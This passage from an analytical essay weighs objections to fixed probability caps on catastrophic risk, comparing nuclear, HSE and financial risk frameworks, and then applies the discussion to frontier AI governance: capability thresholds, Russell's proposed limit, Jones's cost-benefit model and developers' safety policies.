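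A defender could also deny that the harm is linear and say that the same increase in the probability of catastrophe matters far more above 0.0001 than below it. The formula would then favour a quantity. But the critics object that a sudden change at exactly 0.0001 is arbitrary, so the defender can't simply assume one.

### Who can pay for a catastrophe?

The most practical reply to the case for a price is that no company could pay it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) studies people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. An injurer with 30,000 dollars treats an accident that costs 100,000 as if it cost 30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. An electric company with assets of 100 million dollars may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and may spend too little on its safety.

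Shavell finds that a sharp line resists this problem better than a price does. He compares strict liability, under which injurers pay for every accident they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they took less than a set level of care. Suppose an accident would cost a million dollars. Its probability is 10 percent with no precautions, 5 percent if the firm spends 20,000 dollars on them, and 1 percent if it spends 50,000. Spending 50,000 is best for society, so the court makes that the required level. A firm that minimises its own expected cost then chooses as follows:

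| Firm's assets | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $700,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| $300,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

At 700,000 dollars, strict liability is too weak, because spending the extra 30,000 would reduce the firm's expected payment by only 28,000. Under negligence, the same spending removes the firm's liability, which saves it 35,000. Requiring 50,000 dollars of care amounts to capping the probability of an accident at 1 percent, so this result somewhat supports caps, although Shavell doesn't present it that way.

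The last row of the table is closer to a global catastrophe. A company with 50 billion dollars could cover only one two-thousandth of a 100 trillion dollar loss. If it cares only about losing its own assets, Bold costs it about 5 million dollars in expectation, while the expected harm is 10.1 billion. Neither kind of liability would stop it from choosing Bold, even if courts were still working afterwards.

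Governments therefore have to act before the project starts. Shavell suggests that safety rules can help, because a firm has to follow them before it may operate. But he adds that they leave firms with too strong an incentive to take on risky activities, since a firm that obeys the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains. Under a cap of 0.0001, that remaining risk can be worth up to 10 billion dollars per project.

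Other remedies fail when the possible damage is more than anyone could pay for. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that requiring firms to hold assets or insurance may improve their decisions but may also keep out some poorer firms that should be allowed to operate. A requirement to cover 100 trillion dollars would keep out every firm, and no insurer could honour the policy.

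A fee in advance is more promising. Shavell points out in the earlier article that a firm may be able to pay the *expected* loss even if it could never pay the actual one. His example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of about 100,000 dollars. Similarly, a company with 50 billion dollars could pay 10.1 billion for permission to build Bold. So the inability of any company to pay for a catastrophe is a good argument against relying on lawsuits, but not against charging for risk beforehand. The agency would have to estimate the probability to set the fee, but it has to do that to apply a cap as well.

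The fee works well only if developers receive most of the benefits they create. If they keep a tenth, Bold earns them 6 billion dollars but costs 10.1 billion in fees, and Middle earns them 4 billion but costs 9.9 billion. They would therefore build Safe, which has an expected value to society of 9.9 billion. Under a cap, they would build Middle, which has an expected value of 30.1 billion. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 trillion dollars instead, a fee based on that loss would stop them from building Middle, but the cap would not.

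## Do graded limits remove the arbitrariness?

A government could replace a single sharp limit with several limits, a charge that rises with the risk, or a limit that isn't a probability at all. Each option needs its own numbers or judgements, and each answers only some of the four objections, which concern where the limit is set, the jump at the limit, the choice of unit and the choice of event.

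### Tiers for nuclear reactors

The operators of American nuclear plants sometimes want to change equipment or procedures in ways that slightly raise the risk of an accident. NRC's *RG 1.174*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts these changes by how much they add to the yearly frequency of core damage, a severe accident in the reactor:

| Increase per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the change |
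|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A parallel set of tiers, with every figure ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactive material. The scheme therefore needs six numbers, whereas a cap needs only one.

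In return, the jump at the lowest line is small. An operator whose change adds a risk of 1.1 in a million instead of 0.9 has to show that the plant's total risk is acceptable, but the change can still be approved. The line at 1 in 100,000 is more like a cap, although the NRC softens it. The NRC calls the numbers "indicative values only" and the lines between regions "intentionally blurry", and it reviews an application more intensively the closer it comes to a boundary.

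The guidelines become sharp limits when operators approve their own changes. An operator whose figures exceed them can't treat them as met, and has to send the change to the NRC for review. This fits the practical argument for sharp limits, that they restrain people with a stake in the answer. But the NRC's staff need some other reason to approve or refuse a change near the boundary.

The limit on the total makes it harder to split a large change into small ones, but nine changes of 0.9 in a million still add up to 8.1 in a million, so someone has to track the cumulative change. The guide includes a procedure for this. Graded limits also don't settle whether to limit the risk from each reactor or from all of a country's reactors together. If a country has a hundred reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of core damage somewhere is about 1 percent a year.

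### A ceiling with a price below it

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines a cap with cost-benefit analysis. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, divides risks into three regions. For a person's yearly risk of death, the boundaries are:

| Region | Workers | Public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
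| Tolerable | In between | In between | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

HSE archived the document and is moving the framework to web pages, but it said in a notice updated in June 2025 that it does not intend to change the principles.

In the middle region, an employer has to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk it removes. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, and the test can favour safety by letting an employer refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death a year, and a machine guard would halve it. The guard prevents 0.01 deaths a year, worth £10,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the factory has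 to install the guard unless it costs over £100,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, adds that the employer's demonstration that it has met this test should be proportionate to the level of risk.

Like Barrington's filter, this scheme gives weight to the extra danger of Middle over Safe. The jump at the ceiling remains, but HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers, so most decisions depend on the price in the middle region.

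HSE offers some justification for where it puts its lines. People face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so one in a million is tiny by comparison. But two in a million is also tiny by comparison, so this doesn't justify choosing one over the other.

HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It therefore reflects what one government accepted in one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit burst dams or crowd crushes. HSE calls all these criteria guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks".

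### Charging for the excess

Another approach keeps the number t but replaces the prohibition with a charge for going over it:

maximise B(x) − k × max(0, p(x) − t)

Here k is the charge per unit of excess probability. If k is 1,000,000 (1,000 trillion dollars per catastrophe), Bold exceeds the cap of 0.0001 by one in a million and pays 1 billion dollars. Its score is then 59, which beats Middle's 40. The graded charge removes the jump, much as climate economists did by making their penalty grow with the overshoot. But a large enough benefit can now justify any risk, and risks below the cap still carry no charge. Two projects that each carry a risk of 0.00009 pay nothing if the government judges them separately, and about 80 billion dollars if it judges them together.

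The effect of the charge falls between those of a fixed cap and a fixed price. On the earlier frontier, 4000√p, the implied exchange rate at the cap was 200,000. Any k above that keeps the government at exactly 0.0001, because the charge for more risk would exceed the added benefit. Suppose k is 300,000 and the benefits then double. The government accepts more risk until the slope of the new frontier falls to 300,000, at a probability of about 0.000178. The fixed cap would have kept the probability at 0.0001, and the fixed price would have raised it to 0.0004.

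A steeper charge allows smaller breaches of a limit, and operations researchers have proved a general result of this kind. Ermoliev and colleagues showed in 2000 that a problem with one chance constraint is equivalent, in the limit, to a problem with a simple penalty. Branda (2012), in *Chance constrained problems*, extended this to several constraints. He proves that for any cap on the probability of a violation, there is an N large enough that a planner who minimises cost plus N times the expected size of any violation will satisfy the cap.

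If the heating oil company from the earlier example pays a penalty of N dollars for each barrel it is short, and oil still costs 10 dollars a barrel, it buys until the chance of a shortage is 10/N. Raising the penalty from 50 dollars to 1,000 dollars lowers that chance from 20 percent to 1 percent. For any cap on the chance of a shortage, there is a penalty that meets it.

Branda's general proof has a similar logic:

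1. Some option never violates the constraint, and its cost limits how much the planner will ever pay in total.
2. As N grows, the expected violation therefore has to shrink towards zero.
3. Large violations then become improbable. Small ones do too, because Branda assumes that outcomes never fall exactly on the limit with positive probability.

The riskless option is essential, but Branda (2012) grants in *Stochastic programming problems with generalized integrated chance constraints* that assuming one "may be very strong". Standard Oil had no such option, and no penalty could have reduced its chance of a shortage below the level that the coldest winters made unavoidable.

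The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the planner will make the same choice as under the cap. If a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, Branda's penalty is a fixed loss, and the rule is to maximize expected value. A loss above 500,000 makes the government choose Safe over Middle and Bold. Safe satisfies the cap but brings 10 billion dollars, when the cap would have allowed an option that brings 40 billion.

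A steep enough penalty recreates the sharp limit, and sometimes leads to a worse choice. Branda says it is generally unclear how to choose the parameters that deliver a given reliability, and recommends penalties mainly because they make the problem easier to compute. A planner who adjusts N until the probability of failure falls to 0.0001 is still relying on an arbitrary number, even though it no longer appears as an explicit limit.

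A charge could keep an absolute limit and still avoid a jump if it rose without bound as the risk approached t. Suppose the government multiplies the expected loss by 1/(1 − p/t). Middle's risk is 99 percent of the limit, so the government multiplies Middle's expected loss of 9.9 billion dollars by 100 and chooses Safe. Middle and Bold now get nearly the same treatment, but only because the charge almost forbids Middle too.

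### Measuring how bad the worst cases are

Banks and insurers have a different complaint, that caps on probability ignore the size of the loss. Regulators have long used *value at risk*, the loss that a firm has only a given probability of exceeding. Some now prefer *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst cases, which is also called expected shortfall. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020) note in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* that the Basel III banking rules and the Swiss insurance test have adopted it.

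Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and a loss of L, and nothing else can go wrong. If p is no greater than α, the average loss in the worst share α of cases is:

L × p/α

With L at 100 trillion dollars and α at one in a thousand, the average is 9.9 trillion dollars for Middle and 10.1 trillion for Bold. The two averages are now close, but a regulator still has to set a limit. A limit of 10 trillion dollars permits Middle and forbids Bold, as the cap did. In general, a limit of K on the average is equivalent to a cap of αK/L on the probability of catastrophe, so the regulator could have set that cap directly instead of choosing α, K and L.

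Chen and colleagues found a similar equivalence in finance. Basak and Shapiro had concluded that a limit on expected shortfall protects better than a limit on value at risk, for a firm that cares about its total assets. Chen and colleagues model a firm that cares only about what is left for shareholders after it pays its debts. This firm gambles, and in the worst markets it loses everything. Both limits lead it to the same investment strategy, which makes default less frequent but still leaves creditors with nothing when it happens. If failure is always total, a limit on its size can only work by limiting its probability.

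A limit on the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases is more useful when catastrophes vary in size. A cap on the chance of an accident that kills at least 100 people led to different verdicts on Barrington's commanders Boris and Doris. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning and causes an average of 40 deaths in the worst 1 percent of cases, so a limit on that average treats the two commanders alike. This answers the objection that the choice of event is arbitrary, if people can agree on a scale of losses.

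### Sorting risks by abnormality

Some safety rules set a limit without using a probability. The NRC asks operators to preserve several layers of protection, such as the fuel cladding and the containment building. It doesn't let them rely on risk calculations alone, partly because nobody can foresee every way a reactor might fail.

Smith's proposal to ignore abnormal possibilities instead of improbable ones is more general. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need special explanation, given the evidence. Suppose a friend has a headache, and you can offer a pill from a pile of 10 million painkillers, ten of which are poisoned. If we ignore outcomes with a probability below one in 5 million, we can't ignore the one-in-a-million chance of picking a poisoned pill, but we can ignore the one-in-10-million chance of picking any particular poisoned pill. If we treat every pill as a separate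 outcome, we ignore all 10 million, and the threshold theory can't evaluate the choice.

Smith ranks possibilities by how abnormal they are, and "X or Y" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. Nobody can get a risk under the threshold by dividing it up, because at least one part will be as abnormal as the whole. For example, picking a poisoned pill from the pile at random needs no special explanation, and neither does picking any particular one of the ten poisoned pills. By contrast, if the pharmacist had tested every pill, a poisoning would need explaining.

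Smith's rule is about what to ignore, but a government could adapt it by permitting only technologies whose failure would be abnormal. The adapted rule would usually treat Middle and Bold alike, since two extra chances in a million don't make a catastrophe easier to explain. It also passes Huemer's test with two acts, because if a catastrophe from each act is abnormal enough to ignore, so is a catastrophe from one or the other.

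But the same reasoning applies to ten thousand such acts. The government could still ignore their combined risk of about 59 percent, because the limit applies only to each act separately.

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three other objections, and Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies to them:

- *Dominance.* Suppose one act has a utility of 1 in every state, and another has a utility of 1 in most states but −1 in an abnormal one. Someone who ignores the abnormal state may choose the second act, although it is never better and sometimes worse. Smith suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility.
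- *Cheap precautions.* Diabetes is abnormal and treatable, so the theory seems to let people ignore a risk they could easily manage. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence, and symptoms would make the disease less abnormal.
- *Severity.* High levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are rare in building materials but dangerous. Smith denies that rarity makes them abnormal. They would become abnormal if tests had cleared the materials.

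The tie-break applies only to exact ties. If the second act had a utility of 1.001 in the normal states, the theory would permit it, much as a cap let the clinician pick the pink vaccine when it was a cent cheaper.

Smith's reply on radon is convincing, but he accepts that on his theory we can sometimes ignore extremely severe possibilities. He defends this with the example of a shopper choosing between two routes, one of which passes diplomatic buildings and so carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car and indirectly starting a nuclear war. It seems absurd for the shopper to choose on that basis. The example is much less reassuring for a government approving a technology that might itself cause the catastrophe. If the technology is new, people may also disagree about whether its failure would need any special explanation.

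### Which charges do the alternatives answer?

| Alternative | Place | Jump | Unit | Event | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC tiers | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Six boundaries |
| HSE tiers | Partly | Below the ceiling | No | No | Boundaries for workers, the public and large accidents, a price, and a tilt towards safety |
| Charge above t | No | Yes | No | No | t and k |
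| Conditional value at risk | No | No | No | Yes | A share of worst cases, a limit and a scale of losses |
| Abnormality | No | Mostly | Yes, but it ignores totals | Partly | A ranking and a threshold |

No alternative fully justifies where it draws its line, but grading can make the location matter less. When the government paid a charge of 300,000 on the doubled frontier, it chose a probability of 0.000178, and it would have chosen the same probability if t had been 0.00015 instead of 0.0001. Its decision depended on k, the price it was willing to put on a catastrophe.

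## How does the objection apply to limits on catastrophic risk from AI?

AI developers and the governments that regulate them have mostly avoided stating a probability of catastrophe they would accept. Instead, they set *capability thresholds*. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which the developer has to add safeguards or stop.

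In their survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that AI developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk, while aviation and nuclear regulators combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Five months later, in another survey, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) still described developers' thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Their example is "meaningful uplift", a phrase that identifies the right concern about biological weapons but is too vague to enforce consistently.

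The companies' own policies show the same gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company stated its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none documented how it had set one. Several did put a number on the harm, as California did in its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53:

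| Who drew the line | What counts as severe or catastrophic | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |

An accident that kills 75 people counts as a catastrophe under the definition in the first row but not under the other two. So the objection that the choice of event is arbitrary applies even before anyone proposes a limit on its probability.

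### The European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead, according to *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria are tiers that developers must define in advance, in measurable terms and by reference to capabilities. But each company chooses how much risk it finds acceptable.

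Requiring a company to write down its limit early prevents it from loosening the limit shortly before a launch. This doesn't answer the objection that the limit's position is arbitrary, since two companies can set different limits for the same danger and both comply. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and someone has to choose its size too.

### What happens to the risk behind a capability line

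A capability threshold could in principle be based on a probability. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how a regulator or company could do this. It would first set a limit on the risk, then model the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and work back to the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets a limit of 0.0001 per year on the chance of a biological catastrophe that its model helped to cause. Twenty groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and without the model they have no chance of succeeding. If the model gives each group a chance of five in a million, the total is about 0.0001, so the developer draws its line at the level of model skill that would give a group that chance.

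If the number of groups doubles, the same model carries a risk of about 0.0002, twice the limit, but it still passes because its capabilities haven't changed. A developer would have to keep count of the groups to notice. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve companies 10 percent or less on monitoring this kind of outside change.

Risk can also build up from one model to the next. Many developers judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers choose very different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. Each model in a series can then stay under a marginal limit while the total risk keeps rising, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. This is the unit problem that Huemer raised about separate acts, except that the baseline also moves.

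### Three ways to choose a number

If AI developers adopted a cap on the probability of catastrophe, someone would have to pick the figure. Schuett, Choi and colleagues write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung find that regulators outside AI have used three methods: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and cost-benefit analysis.

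Some regulators have looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Suppose driving gives each person a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year. An AI system with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone adds the same risk to each person. But in a country of 300 million, driving kills about 30,000 people every year, while the AI system will almost certainly kill nobody in a given year, with a small chance of killing everyone at once. People who drive to work accept the individual risk in return for a benefit, but we can't infer from that whether they would accept a risk of everyone dying together. Using accepted risks to set a limit gives a reason for where to draw the line on individual risk. It doesn't answer the arbitrariness objection about the event itself, because nobody has revealed a preference about extinction.

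Most regulators in other industries appear to have copied their limits from somewhere else. Many set the same limit on individual risk, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. They agree far less on accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A government that copies one of these limits for AI has to explain why it didn't copy another, and the choice could change the limit by a factor of 100,000.

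None of these rules was designed for a catastrophe that kills everyone, and applying them to one gives strange results. The Dutch nuclear rule limits the probability of an accident with 10 deaths to one in 100,000 per year. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the limit a hundredfold, to one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. For 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about one in 64 sextillion (a sextillion is a 1 followed by 21 zeros). If each tenfold increase lowered the limit only tenfold, it would be about one in 80 trillion. Nobody could show that any technology met either limit, and the two differ by a factor of 800 million.

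Copying a limit from another industry also brings in that industry's units, such as flight hours or reactor-years. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that measuring risk over twelve months might suit AI because it fits the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and so fall outside that period. American space regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). In 2016 they replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but a launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and no other danger would have exceeded the old debris limit and is within the new combined one.

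Few regulators have used cost-benefit analysis to derive a risk limit. Maritime regulators came close. They used company revenues to estimate aviation's benefit for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think AI may need cost-benefit analysis because it may offer benefits that no other industry can match, though they add that revenue would miss much of the value of, say, a scientific breakthrough. Ziosi and colleagues, however, consider the method poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

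This method answers the objection that a cap's location is arbitrary better than the others do, and it makes explicit the trade-off between risk and benefit that critics say a cap hides. But the cap then becomes shorthand for the analysis and has to change when the benefits change. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung partly agree. They think the guidance in HSE's and other frameworks that no benefit can justify a risk in the unacceptable region applies to decision makers who use the threshold, and that whoever sets the threshold should always take benefits into account.

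They also don't propose a strict cap, at least for now. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they want a probability limit to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded the limit might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. This makes the jump at the limit much smaller. It also loses much of the benefit of a sharp line, since a company that wants to go ahead can usually find other considerations to justify doing so.

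### Can AI borrow from aviation and nuclear power?

Some people doubt that the comparison works at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that aviation regulators can use precise limits because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have little history to go on and may face kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. The forum treats capability thresholds as a compromise until better estimates are available. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to obey any limit on probability, but independent researchers describe the same difficulty. Jackson and colleagues note that the standard methods for estimating risk assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and that this assumption fits AI badly.

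Experts at the OECD discussion made similar points and added that a general-purpose system is harder to assess than a reactor. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

That reply seems right about the number. A society can decide how much risk of catastrophe it would accept before anyone can measure the risk, just as it can set a budget before it knows its expenses. The doubts do count against a rule that forbids a model because its estimated risk is 101 in a million rather than 99, since no one can estimate AI risk nearly that precisely. A limit on extinction risk also can never have the kind of safety record that now supports the aviation figure.

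### One in 100 million

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit anyway. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a chance of one in ten million per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

The starting point is strict. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects safety limits from many industries, lists national targets for nuclear reactors. France and Russia aim for one in ten million per year for a large release of radioactive material. The American figure for core damage is one in 10,000, a thousand times looser. Starting from the American figure and making the same adjustment would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

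Russell's adjustment for extinction is harder to defend than his starting point, the limit for a meltdown. He makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, although extinction would be far more than 100 times worse. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many. He may mean only that no reasonable person could set the limit any higher.

The time period is also unclear. The meltdown figure is per year, but Russell gives no period for the AI figure. He adds that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous", which corresponds to an actual risk of about one in 1,000. The same article reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25 and 10 percent, respectively. If one in 1,000 is an annual risk, it matches the 10 percent estimate spread over about a century, but neither estimate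 is close to it if the risk falls within a decade.

Still, these objections matter less than they seem to. If the true risk is anywhere near 10 percent, it exceeds Russell's limit, the looser limit from American reactors and every other limit in the forum post's list. Showing that one in 100 million is arbitrary gives no reason to accept one in ten. The objection that a limit's place is arbitrary matters only when a project's risk falls between the proposed limits.

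Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. They would also need to limit the total risk, as they would with separate caps on pandemics and nuclear war.

### A cutoff from an explicit trade-off

The economist Charles Jones reached very different numbers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) by asking how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones asks how long society should use AI before stopping, which would end both the risk and the growth.

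After T years, consumption c has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−0.01T). If u(c) is the utility of consumption and extinction counts as zero, society should choose T to maximise

e^(−0.01T) × u(c)

Another year brings 10 percent more consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The two balance when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

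Here u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption, so the left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 today. Society should continue until growth has made people rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with γ, the *curvature* of utility. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

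| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

The tolerable risk falls from one in three to about one in forty when only γ changes, and economists disagree about the value of γ. If γ is 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of utility, so there is always more to gain. If γ is higher, people soon have most of the utility that consumption can give them, so they have less reason to risk their lives for more.

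Curvature also determines whether a large enough benefit could justify any risk, which was the problem with Reckless. At a γ of 2, in units that make present utility 6, infinite consumption would raise utility only to 7. A society would therefore accept a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, however much richer AI made it. At a γ of 3 the limit is about 8 percent, and at a γ of 1 there is no limit. So a decision maker who follows expected utility can have a limit on risk that no amount of wealth overrides, without any sudden jump in how they value risk.

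The ceiling applies only to gains in wealth, but Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives. In a simple version, someone has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discounts the future by another 1 percent a year. If AI halved their yearly chance of dying, the rest of their life would be worth a third more, so they would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 25 percent in return. Curvature does not affect this figure, because the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life.

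Jones's stopping point does well against the first two charges. The trade-off determines where it falls, and moving it slightly makes little difference. With a γ of 1, stopping after 39 years instead of 40 lowers expected utility by about 0.005%. Moore's thresholds for moral constraints have the same feature.

In this model, however, society should start using AI if the yearly risk is below 0.10/6, or about 1.7 percent, whichever γ in the table is used. A regulator who capped the yearly risk could decide whether to begin without settling the dispute about curvature, but one who capped the total risk would have to settle it.

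The assumptions also favor AI. Someone who cares about future generations might think extinction twice as bad as Jones's figure of 6 implies, without thinking growth any more valuable. A year of life would then count as 12, which is above 10, so society should never start. Russell would have to reject even the cautious rows of the table, where people accept a 1 percent risk each year. That is at least a million times his limit, if his limit is yearly. People this far apart are unlikely to agree on a number, mostly because they differ on what counts as a benefit and a loss.

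### OpenAI and the Critical level

Two limits began to apply in 2026, though neither was a probability. OpenAI's safety policy sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with Critical above High. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it was the company's first model at that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI began to release the model two days later. According to Axios, the company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

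A cap on probability could have had the same result, even though the company may seem to have crossed its own line and carried on. A cap applies to an option together with its safeguards. If a full release would be too dangerous, the developer can consider a restricted version, which would have less benefit and less risk. The cap would permit that version if the restrictions worked well enough. Crossing the Critical line changed the terms of the release, which is a much smaller jump than a ban.

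The capability line gives outsiders no way to check the result. With a stated probability, they could ask whether the restricted model's risk was 99 chances in a million or 5,000, dispute the estimate, and work out how much benefit OpenAI gave up per unit of risk. Without one, they can see that the company gave up something but can't tell how much that reduced the risk. It is then hard to argue that the line hides a rate of exchange between benefit and risk, because the reduction in risk is unknown.

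### Anthropic and the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. As Semafor and Transformer reported that month, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

One argument for the change uses the implied exchange rate. Suppose a pause has the same cost and effect as the step from Bold to Middle, which came to 10 quadrillion dollars per catastrophe avoided. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model three times out of four anyway, the pause avoids only a quarter as much risk, so keeping to the same limit costs 40 quadrillion dollars per catastrophe avoided.

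But the rival can reason in the same way, so both companies may go ahead even if each would gladly have accepted its share of the burden of a joint pause. In discussing baselines, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warned that if estimates of a model's risk took competitors' expected systems into account, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

The revision also shows that the pledge had been a placeholder or shorthand for a price, since a company that treats a limit as a constraint has no reason to drop it because a competitor is close behind. That isn't necessarily a criticism, because circumstances had changed and a placeholder is meant to be revised. But it weakens the practical case for sharp lines, which depends on people keeping to the line when they have a strong reason to cross it. Anthropic had set the limit and was also the company that wanted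 it changed. If a regulator set a limit for every developer, a company would not have to weigh the risk of losing ground to a rival with a looser one. This adds to the reasons Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give for leaving the number to regulators.
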